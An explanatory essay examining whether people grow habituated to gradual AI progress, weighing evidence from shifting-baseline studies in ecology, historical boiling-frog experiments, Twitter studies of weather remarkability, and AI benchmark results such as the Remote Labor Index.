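# Shifting Baselines and Habituation to Gradual AI Progress

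## What it would mean to get used to AI progress

Artificial intelligence has improved quickly in the 2020s through a long series of product releases, and people tend to compare each one with the one just before it. Some writers on AI worry that if every new system is only somewhat better than the last, people may come to treat each level of ability as ordinary soon after it arrives, and no single release may ever seem like a reason to act. This concern draws on shifting baseline syndrome, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly's name for a change in what people accept as normal because they judge by conditions they have known themselves. It also draws on the old story of the frog that stays in slowly heated water until it dies. Both depend on a baseline, the earlier state against which a person judges whether something has changed.

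### Frontier models and benchmarks

An AI model is a program trained on very large amounts of text, images and other data to produce answers, computer code or actions. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it would not count as one now.

New models arrive more and more often. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted one release every 38 days across the major laboratories in 2023, every 29 days in 2024, every 14 in 2025 and every 8 in the part of 2026 he covered. These figures pool all the laboratories, so a customer of any one of them waits longer. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, is dated September 1, twelve weeks later, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on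 November 9, about ten weeks after that.

Researchers measure how much better a new model is using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. As long as the tasks and the rule stay the same, a benchmark can serve as a fixed reference, meaning a record, test or unchanged model that lets people compare later states with the same earlier one. Memory is a poor substitute, since few users could say precisely what a chatbot got wrong two years ago.

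On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance work, the best AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools) completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard in October 2025. By November 2026, the best agent completed 41.3%.

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI assembled the benchmark described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It holds 240 projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each comes with the written brief, the input files and the finished product that a professional made. The projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The median project took its human author 11.5 hours and cost $200. To score an AI agent, trained evaluators compare its product with the professional's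 and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's product at least as good as the human one.

A near miss counts as a failure under this rule. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a ring that Claude Fable 5 designed for one of the projects. The ring was far better than those from earlier models, but it would fail because its prongs were crudely rounded and no professional jeweller would hand it over. A model can therefore improve a good deal without changing the automation rate, and a later, smaller improvement can then make many projects pass at once.

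Mazeika and colleagues also excluded much of what freelancers do from the index, including physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to show, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the remaining tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean AI could take over a whole digital profession. Their organisation, the research group Epoch AI, has since tried six models on tasks from its own daily work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The 41.3% is best read as a share of self-contained projects, which means much less than the same share of jobs would, but it is still about sixteen times the figure a year earlier.

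Progress between those two figures was uneven. The best rate rose from 2.5% to 4.17% with Claude Opus 4.6, then jumped to 15.8% with Fable 5. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, a newsletter on AI research, dated that jump to July 2026 and gave the new rate as 16.1%.) Some of the jump may be due to the test setup. For the newer models, the Center for AI Safety supplied a desktop with more than thirty professional programs, allowed up to 24 hours per project, and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 21.3% for a sister model, Opus 5.5, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

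### Catastrophic risk

People who worry about getting used to AI progress are usually thinking of catastrophic risk, the chance that AI contributes to harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Getting used to better freelance work would not matter much if AI progress brought nothing else.

AI companies now test for some of this before they release a model. On its page for Fable 5.2, Anthropic lists wide-reaching cyberattacks and dangerous bioweapons as possible misuses, and it blocks or limits the model's help in those fields. The company's September assessment of Fable 5.1 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.1, also covered AI that automates AI research, and alignment risk, which is roughly the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone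 with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

That last change is a fair example of the kind the habituation argument is about. A move from "very low" to "low" is one step on a verbal scale, reported on one of about two hundred pages, for one of several models released that season. It is hard to imagine it attracting much public attention. The question is whether a series of such steps could add up to a change that should have.

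 (The "two hundred pages" is a guess at the document's length, not a count, and nothing turns on it.)

### The argument in four premises

Writers seldom set the argument out in full. It comes to four premises:

1. AI improves in steps that are small next to what came just before.
2. People judge each step against recent AI, not against a fixed earlier state.
3. Alarm follows the felt size of the step, not the level that AI has reached.
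4. Societies act on alarm, so they act too late.

The first premise is about AI, the next two are about individual psychology, and the last is about politics. The conclusion depends on all four. If AI sometimes improves in large leaps, people will still be shocked. If governments act on expert advice or court rulings while the public stays calm, the loss of alarm does less damage than the argument implies.

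The Remote Labor Index gives some reason to check the first premise before accepting it. The automation rate rose from 15.8% with Fable 5 to 17.9% with Fable 5.1, which is the kind of step the premise describes (the two figures come from different publishers, so the gap is approximate). About ten weeks later, Fable 5.2 more than doubled the rate.

The list also depends on the assumption that the level AI has reached, or will soon reach, deserves alarm. The boiling-frog effect is a failure to react to a harmful change because it comes gradually, even though the harm is as great as if it came at once. So someone who thinks advanced AI is safe can accept that people have grown calm about it and see nothing wrong.

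### Standard, forecast and alarm

"Getting used to AI" can refer to a change in a person's standard, forecast or alarm. The standard is the quality a person requires before calling an AI's output acceptable or impressive. The forecast is what the person believes AI will be able to do, and when. Alarm is worry about harm from AI. A person can be deeply impressed by a model, or expect much more from it, without being alarmed.

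A hypothetical translator, Ines, has used AI models on appliance manuals since 2024. At first, a draft that needed only an hour of correction delighted her, but her standard has risen, and now a single wrong term annoys her. She still expects human translators to check manuals in 2035, and news about AI and bioweapons troubles her as much as before.

Her forecast could have changed instead. Suppose she reads about the Remote Labor Index and now expects AI to handle a whole manual alone in 2028 rather than 2035. She still marks drafts as strictly as she did the week before, and she is no more worried, because she had been hoping to give up manuals and translate novels.

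Or suppose that only Ines's alarm changes. In 2025 a report on AI-designed pathogens kept her awake. Similar reports followed every few weeks, and by the end of 2026 she skims them over breakfast. Her beliefs about what AI will be able to do haven't changed, and she holds her drafts to the same standard as before. The argument depends on this kind of change, and a complaint about a wrong term is not evidence of it.

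Even here, her calm has more than one possible explanation. She may have habituated, meaning that she responds less to the reports because they have been repeated. But she may also have reasoned that if such attacks were easy, somebody would have carried one out by now. That would be learning from evidence, though she might be mistaken, and a critic would have to answer it with an argument about the risk.

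Forecasts also matter to the argument because they allow an exception to it. Someone unmoved by the latest release can still be alarmed by where two years of releases are heading.

### The frog and people's own skills

Writers on AI also use the frog image to claim that people lose the skill and patience to work unaided over years of handing tasks to AI, even though each handoff seems to do little harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this claim in three randomized experiments with 1,222 participants.

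In the first experiment, 354 people worked on fraction problems. For twelve problems, one group had an AI assistant in a sidebar that was preloaded with the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

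Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this comparison. They had excluded participants who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but the assistant could help weak participants pass that filter. So they repeated the experiment with 667 people and screened them with a pretest before any AI appeared. The gap narrowed, with the AI group solving 71% of problems and the other group 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group again did worse once it had to work without the assistant, scoring 76% against 89%, and it skipped more.

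How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, the decline was concentrated among the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have already differed in ways that explain the result.

All this happened within sessions of about 15 minutes. The experiments are good evidence of a quick effect, but they provide no evidence of the slow kind described in the boiling-frog story. Liu and colleagues say the effect might accumulate over months or years and call for longer studies.

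If those studies confirmed it, they would still neither support nor weaken the four premises. Skills could erode even if AI never improved again, and a person who has never used a chatbot can get used to AI progress by reading the news. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that when AI finishes tasks in seconds, people's sense of how long a task should take shifts, and working alone starts to feel harder than it did. This is where the two claims are closest, because it also involves a shifting baseline, but people would use that baseline to judge their own effort rather than AI progress.

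## Shifting baseline syndrome in ecology

Pauly, a fisheries scientist, coined the name "shifting baseline syndrome" in 1995 in a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that fisheries scientists use the fish stocks they find at the start of their careers as the baseline for measuring later losses. By the time they retire, the stocks are smaller, and their successors take the smaller stocks as normal.

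Suppose a fish stock of 100,000 tonnes shrinks by 30% over the career of each generation of scientists. It falls to 70,000 tonnes, then to 49,000, then to about 34,000. Three generations each see the same moderate loss, while about two thirds of the fish disappear. Each generation may be right about the years it worked and still set recovery targets too low, because a scientist who started at 49,000 tonnes will regard a return to 49,000 as a full recovery.

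*The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023) counted 1,560 citations of the essay by March 2023. The paper also identified a forerunner, the Australian fisheries official H. C. Dannevig, who in 1903 asked fishers whether Murray cod were as plentiful as before and noticed that opinion changed very evenly from the younger men to the older ones.

A similar idea came out of child psychology in the same year as Pauly's essay. Kahn and Friedman (1995), in *Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community*, interviewed 72 schoolchildren about nature and pollution. Most of the children thought it was morally wrong to pollute a waterway. But Jones (2021), in *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, a doctoral thesis from Royal Holloway, University of London, reports that they tolerated more environmental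 damage than the researchers had expected. One explanation is that children take whatever surroundings they grow up in as normal. Kahn (2002), in *Children's Affiliations with Nature*, called this environmental generational amnesia. The interviews did not test this explanation, since Kahn and Friedman had no older neighbours to compare the children with.

### How to recognise the syndrome

For more than a decade, researchers used these ideas without agreeing on what would count as evidence. Papworth, Rist and colleagues proposed some rules in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009) and divided the syndrome into two forms. In generational amnesia, newcomers never learn about earlier conditions, usually because older people don't tell them. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change believe things were always as they are now.

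To find either form, a researcher must first show that something changed. If sparrows are as common in a village as they were twenty years ago, the villagers who report no change are right. The researcher must then check what people say against independent data, such as bird counts. Without the counts, the researcher can't tell whether old and young villagers disagree because the young don't know about a real decline or because the old remember more birds than there were.

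Once both conditions hold, the pattern of errors shows whether the amnesia is generational or personal. Under generational amnesia, people of all ages describe the present correctly, but how well they describe the past depends on their age or experience. Under personal amnesia, people see no difference between past and present, whatever their age.

Papworth and colleagues also separated the two amnesias from three other possibilities: memory illusion, in which people remember a change that did not happen; change blindness, in which people fail to notice a real change; and accurate perception of the situation.

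Change blindness is easy to confuse with personal amnesia, because in both cases a person will say that nothing has changed. Someone with personal amnesia knows what conditions are like now and assumes they were the same in the past. If the person's description fits the past instead, they probably have change blindness and believe that old conditions still hold.

Papworth and colleagues tested their rules on three cases. In two of them, both about bushmeat hunters, they lacked the biological data to reach a conclusion. In the third, they asked 50 residents of a Yorkshire village to name the three most common birds at the time and twenty years earlier, then compared the answers with bird census records. Older and more experienced residents were more accurate about the past. But 18 of the 50 (36%) named the same three species for both dates, and these tended to be birds that were common at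 the time of the survey. The researchers took this as evidence of personal amnesia.

The evidence is thin because it comes from one village and a fairly short run of bird records. A list of three names is also a crude measure of memory. Someone who isn't sure what was common twenty years ago may well repeat the answer they just gave, as a guess rather than a belief about the past.

### A larger test with birds

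In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise with 330 people in southeast England and ten bird species. Participants ranked the species they recognised from most to least common, once for the present and once for the year they turned 18. The researchers compared each ranking with national bird survey data for the participant's county. They scored agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

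Older and younger people were about equally accurate about the present. For the past, agreement rose by 0.007 for each year of age, which would amount to a gap of 0.28 between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. Jones and colleagues concluded that they had found generational amnesia.

The term "generational amnesia" doesn't fit this result well, because it concerns what newcomers don't know about the time before them, and a 25-year-old in this survey was describing birds seen seven years earlier. Participants of different ages were also describing different years, and some years may have been easier to get right than others. House sparrow numbers in England fell by 70% between 1977 and 2016, while wrens more than doubled over a slightly longer period and now outnumber sparrows in Britain. Someone who has always thought of the sparrow as the most common garden bird would therefore score well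 on the 1970s and worse on 2018, even without any specific memories. That could help explain why older people did better on the past. It might also explain the odd finding that participants generally agreed with the records more closely for the past than for the present.

Jones and colleagues also asked whether each species had increased, declined or stayed the same. Older people did no better than younger ones on this question. People who could recognise more species from photographs scored better, and they tended to have learned about birds from experience and from books.

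Personal amnesia was rare. Among the 199 people who had lived in the region both at 18 and at the time of the survey, and whose local birds had changed in between, 37 gave the same ranking for both dates. Jones and colleagues counted only four of them (2% of the 199) as showing personal amnesia, because only their rankings agreed completely with the current data. Under this strict test, someone who was sure nothing had changed but mixed up two moderately common species would not be counted. The true share could therefore be higher than 2%, though it would have to be much higher to match the 36% in Yorkshire.

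### Counting the studies

The broadest survey of the evidence gives more support to the syndrome. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, collected 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of how people of different ages perceived their environment. In 55 of the 64 measures they could classify, older people had the higher baseline, meaning that they remembered a richer environment or reported more decline.

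The studies differed too much to average, so Soga and Gaston counted votes. They gave each measure one vote according to its direction, regardless of the result's size or statistical significance. If a measure contained several results, at least about 70% of them had to point the same way. If each direction had been equally likely, the probability of such a lopsided vote would have been below one in a thousand.

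The 64 measures exclude 13 others with unclear or conflicting results. With those included, older people held higher baselines in 71% of cases instead of 86%. Results also varied by subject. In studies of natural resources, most of them about fish, 22 measures fit the pattern and 1 did not, while studies of climate change produced most of the unclear results. Soga and Gaston suspect that publication bias explains some of the fisheries result. Researchers in that field often set out to find an age difference, and those who found none may not have published.

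A vote count also doesn't show the size of the effect, which varied widely. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers saw over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did. Other researchers found almost no difference between age groups.

The studies averaged 2.0 out of 5 on a standard quality checklist, the lowest score that Soga and Gaston class as moderate. Only about 16% justified their sample size, and about half considered at least one other factor, such as gender, that might explain the age difference.

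More basically, most of these studies would not pass the test that Papworth and colleagues set. They show that old and young people disagree, but few have detailed records of what the local environment used to be like. Soga and Gaston reply that nearly all the studies took place where the environment really was getting worse, so memory illusion is unlikely to explain much. That is a fair answer to the concern that older people misremember the past as better than it was, but it doesn't address the simpler possibility that both groups are right. Many of the studies asked people how much change they had perceived, and a farmer of 70 has lived through more change than a farmer of 20, so he could report more of it without either man having forgotten anything.

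All 73 studies in the review compared age groups at a single moment rather than following the same people over time, so they cannot show whether a community's idea of normal is changing or whether its young and old have always seen things differently.

More recent work suggests that the syndrome is not inevitable, even where the environment has been degraded. In *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) studied two rural communities in northeastern Brazil, one beside a badly degraded forest and the other beside a protected one. They asked residents whether medicinal trees had become more or less available since their childhood or first contact with them. Answers did not differ by age group in either community. The researchers suggest that older residents pass their knowledge on to younger ones, but also note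 that many of the species grow in people's orchards. They had no counts of the trees themselves, so the agreement between age groups doesn't show that the answers were accurate.

### Whether forgetting reduces concern

The argument about AI depends on people losing track of how far things have moved and being less alarmed as a result. Ecologists similarly claim that the syndrome weakens support for conservation, and Jones and colleagues were the first to test this directly. They asked participants to score each bird's need for conservation attention from 0 to 5, and looked at the three species in steepest decline.

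For the house sparrow, the odds of giving a higher score rose by 3.6% with each year of age, and for the tree pipit by 3.1%. For the cuckoo they found no effect of age. (Their abstract mentions an age effect for three declining species, but the detailed results support only two.)

Forgetting probably doesn't explain this. If older people worry more because they know about the decline, the age effect should depend on whether they perceived one, and it did not. Older people also gave higher scores to blue tits and goldfinches, neither of which has declined over the long term. Perhaps they just care more about garden birds. The better evidence comes from the tree pipit, for which a mistaken belief about change did go with less concern. The odds of a higher score were 85% lower among people who thought its numbers were stable than among those who knew they were falling. But this held for only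 one of the three species, and the result was barely statistically significant.

Pauly's original claim was about professionals, for whom the evidence is even weaker. Jones found only three earlier studies of the syndrome among conservation managers, and none had compared managers' perceptions directly with biological data. She and her supervisors interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who manage, monitor or set targets for birds in England. They asked about the current, maximum and target numbers of six species, then compared the answers of more and less experienced people. Experience made no significant difference to any of the answers.

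The sample was only 44 people, so the study could have missed a real effect. However, Jones calculated that the differences she saw were too small to matter much in practice, even if a larger study confirmed them. One possible reason the differences were small is that people who run nature reserves can check bird counts instead of relying on memory, though she did not test this.

Ecologists have good evidence that older and younger people often describe environmental change differently. They have much less evidence that this is because people have forgotten or never learned what happened, and very little that it changes what anyone does. Alleway and colleagues likewise say that empirical evidence for how the syndrome works is lacking. Writers who cite shifting baselines as an established law of psychology and then apply it to AI are therefore overstating the evidence.

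### The same errors about AI

The scheme of Papworth and colleagues is still useful for AI because it splits a vague complaint about people "getting used to it" into separate, testable claims. The table below applies the scheme to Ines, the hypothetical translator. Her first AI drafts took an hour to correct, and the latest models' drafts need only a few changes.

| Pattern | Did the AI change? | What people report | Example |
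|---|---|---|---|
| Generational amnesia | Yes | Everyone describes the present correctly, but newcomers are wrong about the past | A translator who joined the office in autumn 2026 assumes that AI drafts were always this good. Ines remembers the hour of corrections. |
| Personal amnesia | Yes | People who lived through the change think things were always as they are now | Ines has forgotten the hour of corrections and believes that drafts never needed more than a few changes. |
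| Change blindness | Yes | People do not notice the change | A colleague who gave up on AI in 2024 thinks that a draft still takes an hour to correct. |
| Memory illusion | No | People report a change that did not happen | One client insists on an old model, which the office still runs unaltered. Ines is sure that its drafts have got worse. |
| Accurate perception | Yes or no | People's reports match the records | Ines says that the new models have improved and the old one hasn't, and her saved drafts bear her out. |

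Unlike the others, the colleague who gave up on AI is calm because he underestimates what AI can do today. The newcomer knows today's AI well but underestimates how quickly it got there. Showing her a draft from 2024 would correct this, but showing him one would only reinforce his low opinion of AI.

Generational amnesia about AI depends on when a person started using it. Age is a poor guide to that, since a newcomer may be sixty years old, even if age turns out to matter for how worried people are. Papworth and colleagues made a similar point about birdwatchers, since someone who started last year has little experience at any age.

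### What is different about AI

Pauly was writing about decline, whereas AI models have been improving. Ecologists call the upward version "lifting baselines", in which people take a recovered or improved state as normal. Jones, for example, describes a Scottish moor where local people opposed the planting of a wood and, a generation later, stopped it from being felled. Alleway and colleagues note that people sometimes regard a recovering species as overabundant because they never knew it when it was common. But in Soga and Gaston's review, younger people held the higher baseline in only 9 of 77 measures, and most of those results were not statistically significant. Soga and Gaston could not tell whether upward shifts are rare or seldom studied.

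The direction of change matters because it affects why people need the old baseline. A stock of 34,000 tonnes sounds like plenty of fish to anybody who doesn't know that there used to be 100,000. Fisheries scientists need the old figure to see that something is wrong and to decide what to restore. With AI, the danger comes from the level of capability reached, which people can examine directly. If today's model would help someone make a biological weapon, people can be alarmed by that without knowing anything about earlier models such as GPT-4.

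Such a person doesn't know how fast AI is improving. Someone who believes that AI agents could always complete about 40% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index has little reason to expect that agents will soon complete most of them, while someone who knows that the figure was 2.5% in October 2025 has more. Forgetting would therefore distort people's forecasts first, and would reduce their alarm only where it depends on those forecasts. This makes the analogy weaker than it looks for dangers already present, and rather stronger for dangers that people would have to anticipate.

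The timescale is also different. Pauly's mechanism depends on scientists retiring and taking their memories with them, but most people who used GPT-4 in 2023 are still around, and any of them could tell a newcomer what it was like. For these users, the argument would have to rely on personal amnesia, and the ecological evidence for that comes from only 18 villagers in Yorkshire and four people in southeast England. On the other hand, people might find it harder to keep apart a dozen versions of a chatbot over three years than to remember the birds of their youth, though the bird studies can't show whether they do.

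Records of AI progress are also far better than those of most ecological change. Jones and colleagues could do their study only because volunteers had been counting British birds since 1966, and most species in most places have no comparable records. Records of AI include dated benchmark results, archived outputs and, in some cases, old models that still run.

People may not consult these records. Although Pauly's essay is often cited, Alleway and colleagues say that researchers have not widely adopted information from the past. Soga and Gaston add that telling people about earlier environmental conditions often has a limited and short-lived effect. People who do consult records must still choose a starting point. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen about sixteenfold since October 2025, but less than threefold when measured from Fable 5. Both figures are correct, so someone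 who wanted reassurance could choose the later starting point.

### A study that nobody seems to have done

No one appears to have published a study that tests how accurately people remember what AI could do at an earlier date. Without one, claims that the public has forgotten how weak AI recently was are guesses. Such a study would not be very hard to run, and the bird research shows several mistakes to avoid.

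Researchers could recruit people who began using AI in different years from 2023 to 2026 and show them tasks such as translating a page of a manual or drawing up plans for a small house. Participants would judge how well the best models do each task now and how well the best models did it in, say, December 2024. Asking everyone about the same date would avoid the problem in the southeast England survey, where each age group described a different period. The researchers would check the answers against model outputs and test results from that time.

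Some tasks should be ones on which AI has hardly improved. Otherwise a participant who believes that AI is getting better at everything would score well without remembering anything, and the researchers could not detect memory illusion. They would also need to ask what participants had used AI for, because someone who has only asked a chatbot to correct spelling may accurately report little improvement. Jones and colleagues similarly excluded two participants whose local birds had not changed in rank since the participants were 18.

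A survey about AI progress should include people who started using AI early. In her thesis, Jones found that bird surveys whose participants had a narrow range of experience could need up to 45% more participants to detect the same relationship than surveys with a wide range. A survey made up mostly of people who first tried AI in 2026 would have this weakness.

The second premise of the habituation argument, that people judge each step against recent AI, could hold even if people remember older AI well. Ines may remember the drafts of 2024 and still compare each new model with last month's. So the researchers should also ask participants which earlier AI they had in mind when they called a new model impressive or disappointing. To test the third premise, that alarm depends on how large the step feels, they could show a random half of the participants some outputs from 2024 before asking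 everyone how worried they are and what they expect by 2030. If the old outputs changed people's forecasts but not their alarm, a better memory of AI's past would do little to make people more worried.

A longer version would follow the same people over two years. They could write down now what they think AI can and cannot do, and later try to recall their answers. Researchers could still start such a study while AI models are changing, but ecologists can no longer do this for the birds of 1966.

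## The boiling frog, in animals and in people's response to weather

According to the frog story, a frog dropped into boiling water jumps out, while a frog in slowly heated water stays until it dies. The first half is wrong, because boiling water kills a frog before it can jump. Several nineteenth-century physiologists tested the second half.

Friedrich Goltz, a German physiologist, experimented on frogs in 1869 while looking for the location of the soul. He heated their water from 17.5°C to 56°C in about ten minutes. A frog whose brain he had removed sat still throughout. An intact frog grew uneasy at 25°C, struggled to get out and died at 42°C, according to an 1873 account quoted in Grist's *Turns out humans are not like slowly boiling frogs*.

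In 1872 another researcher, Heinzmann, reported that intact frogs would also sit still if he heated them slowly enough. He raised the temperature from about 21°C to 37.5°C over 90 minutes, which is less than 0.2°C a minute, compared with Goltz's 3.8°C. In 1875 Carl Fratscher heated frogs even more slowly, at roughly 0.12°C a minute, and two of them stayed in the water until they stopped breathing. In another trial he turned up the flame partway through, and the frog became agitated and tried to escape.

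Modern zoologists mostly dismiss the story. Victor Hutchison, who studied how amphibians cope with heat, called it "entirely incorrect" in 2002. He explained that when researchers warm the water by about 1°C a minute, frogs become more and more active and jump out if they can. Some newer experiments use a dry box instead of water. *Does behavioral thermal tolerance predict distribution pattern and habitat use*, a study of two South American species, describes a heated metal box with a movable lid and a thin probe that records the frog's body temperature until the animal leaves.

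Researchers in São Paulo heated 15 well-hydrated bullfrogs in a dry container, at rates from 0.17°C to 0.87°C a minute. All of them left, at an average body temperature of 35.9°C, and the heating rate did not affect the temperature at which they left. *Heat-Induced Hatching*, a study of treefrog embryos, adds that animals usually leave before they reach the temperature at which their bodies fail. But 8 of 15 severely dehydrated bullfrogs stayed in the container and died.

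The usual story is therefore false of healthy, intact frogs. Fratscher may still have been right about very slow heating, since he heated his frogs more slowly than the São Paulo team did, and in water. The bullfrogs are the better comparison for the argument about AI. They left at a certain temperature however fast it had risen, so they responded to the level and not to the size of the latest step. The argument's third premise is that people respond to the latest step instead. Experiments on frogs can't settle that, but studies of how people react to weather come closer.

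### How comment on unusual weather fades

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, used Twitter to find out what weather Americans treat as normal. They collected all 2.18 billion tweets with a location in the continental United States from March 2014 to November 2016, posted by 12.8 million users. They used a list of words to identify tweets about weather and checked 6,000 classifications by hand. They measured how remarkable a temperature was by the number of weather tweets in a county that week, adjusted for how many people there used Twitter.

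They measured unusual weather against a fixed reference, the average temperature from 1981 to 1990 for each county and each week of the year. If the third week of January averaged 2°C in a county during the 1980s and −1°C in 2015, the 2015 week had an anomaly of −3°C.

Moore and colleagues compared counties with different temperature histories, because less than three years of tweets can't show directly how the same people react to a fifth or tenth cold winter. Some counties had warmed a good deal since the 1980s at certain times of year, while others had barely changed or had cooled. The researchers used 15 years of temperature records for each county to estimate how past anomalies altered the response to a present one. They also controlled for rain, cloud, humidity, lasting differences between counties and changes that affected the whole country in a given year.

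People commented more on weather that was unusual for the place and season. In mild weeks, they commented about equally on unusual warmth and unusual cold. In cold weeks they commented mainly on extra cold, and in hot weeks mainly on extra heat.

People commented less as the unusual temperatures persisted. In the coldest quarter of the sample, a week 3°C below the old average prompted extra tweets about the weather at first, but not in counties that had been that cold for more than five years in a row. The response to an extra 3°C in hot and humid weeks faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise.

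Moore and colleagues also estimated which earlier years people compare current weather with. Anomalies from two to eight years earlier cancelled out the effect of a current anomaly, and those from two to four years earlier had the most influence. People therefore seem to judge the weather against a baseline of roughly the past two to eight years. This baseline shifts much faster than the one in Pauly's account of shifting baseline syndrome, which takes a generation to change.

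If the baseline keeps moving at that speed, large changes can look small. Moore and colleagues applied this moving baseline to 40 simulations of the century's climate under very high emissions. The United States warms greatly relative to 1981–2010, but a typical year is only slightly warmer than people expect from the moving baseline, and 26% of years are cooler than they expect.

The figure of two to eight years comes only from cold weeks. Moore and colleagues preferred these because the estimates were more precise and the fading was slower, so the choice, if anything, lengthens the baseline. The evidence on heat is weaker than news reports of the study imply. When the researchers included hot places with dry air, the initial response to unusual heat shrank and the estimates of how it faded became very uncertain.

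The study is also better evidence of habituation than of the boiling-frog effect in the strict sense. A county that turned 3°C colder overnight and stayed that way for six years would show the same fading response as one that cooled gradually. Moore and colleagues measured the effect of repetition and did not compare a gradual change with a sudden one of the same size.

### Comment faded, but mood did not

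People may stop mentioning the cold for two quite different reasons. They may have adapted by buying warmer coats and insulating their houses, so that the cold no longer bothers them, which would be good news. Or the cold may no longer surprise them, even though it makes them as miserable as it did the first time.

Moore and colleagues separated these possibilities by measuring mood. They took the tweets that contained no weather words, scored them with two standard programs that rate words as positive or negative, and subtracted the negative score from the positive. Had they included weather tweets, a drop in complaints about the cold would have looked like an improvement in mood.

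Extra cold in cold weeks and extra heat in hot, humid weeks made these other tweets more negative, even after five to ten years of continuous exposure, long after the extra tweets about the weather had stopped. People had apparently stopped remarking on conditions that still made them unhappy. Without this step, the study would have shown only that people comment less on weather they are used to.

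Other researchers have found more adaptation. In *Adaptation cannot keep pace with projected temperature increase*, Chen, Tan-Soo and Ye (2023) used a Chinese survey that followed the same people over time. Hot days lowered people's reported well-being less in 2018 than in 2010, and less in the hottest counties than in the coolest ones. But they projected that adaptation would keep up with warming only if the world cut its emissions to net zero.

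Adaptation probably depends on what people can do about the weather. *A 43-Million-Person Investigation into Weather and Expressed Sentiment in a Changing Climate* (Wang, Obradovich and Zheng, 2020) studied posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. It found that centralised winter heating made people's mood more resilient to cold, but air conditioning made no substantial difference in summer. *Unequal impacts of rising temperatures on global human sentiment* (Wang, Guetta-Jeanrenaud and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 billion posts from 157 countries. It projected that warming would make average mood 2.3% lower in 2100 than in 2019, even after allowing for adaptation as people grow richer.

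The American study may have missed some adaptation to heat because it covered only humid places, which excluded hot states such as Texas and Arizona, where air conditioning is common. So "no adaptation" is too strong as a general rule about people and temperature. These objections are weaker against the narrower finding that comments about the weather can decline much faster than the harm it causes.

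### What tweets can and cannot show

Tweets record what people chose to post at the time, so researchers don't have to rely on memories of past winters. Moore and colleagues could also use them to measure comments about the weather and mood in the same places over the same weeks. But people who share their location on Twitter are an unusual group. Young, Arthur and Williams (2025), in *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users*, report that fewer than 1% of tweets have a location tag.

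Many weather tweets come from automated or specialist weather accounts. Young and colleagues started with about 1.1 million British tweets containing the word "weather" and discarded more than 60% of them, mostly for this reason. Moore and colleagues estimated from a sample that media organisations wrote under 5% of the tweets in their data. They acknowledged that news coverage might still influence what everyone else posts, in which case some of the fading would reflect a loss of interest among editors as well as the public.

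The mood scores are also crude. Young and colleagues warn that programs with a fixed score for each word are probably biased, because words change meaning with the topic and the region. Constant regional differences should matter little here, since the American study compared each place with itself. Young and colleagues also cite research that doesn't use word scores, on suicide rates and emergency department visits, which likewise found no adaptation to rising temperatures.

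Later work on social media fits the finding about how much people comment. *Social Sensing of Heatwaves* compared Britain, the United States and Australia and found the most tweets in Britain, even though its heatwave was the mildest. One likely reason is that Britain's heat was the most unusual by local standards. Moore and colleagues had suggested that storms, floods and wildfires might be harder to get used to than unusual temperatures, but Young and colleagues cite a study in which extreme weather events also drew less attention as they became more frequent.

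The most important limit for the argument about AI is that people who don't post about the weather may still have noticed it and may still be worried. Grist's *Your weather tweets are showing your climate amnesia* quotes Peter Howe, a geographer at Utah State University, who accepts that the fading is real but questions what it means for public opinion. In his own survey research, people in 89 countries could tell that temperatures were rising. The share of Americans who told pollsters they were worried about climate change rose by 16 percentage points in the five years after 2013, to nearly 70%. Moore's tweets come from the middle of that period, so comments on unusual temperatures were fading quickly while alarm about the climate grew.

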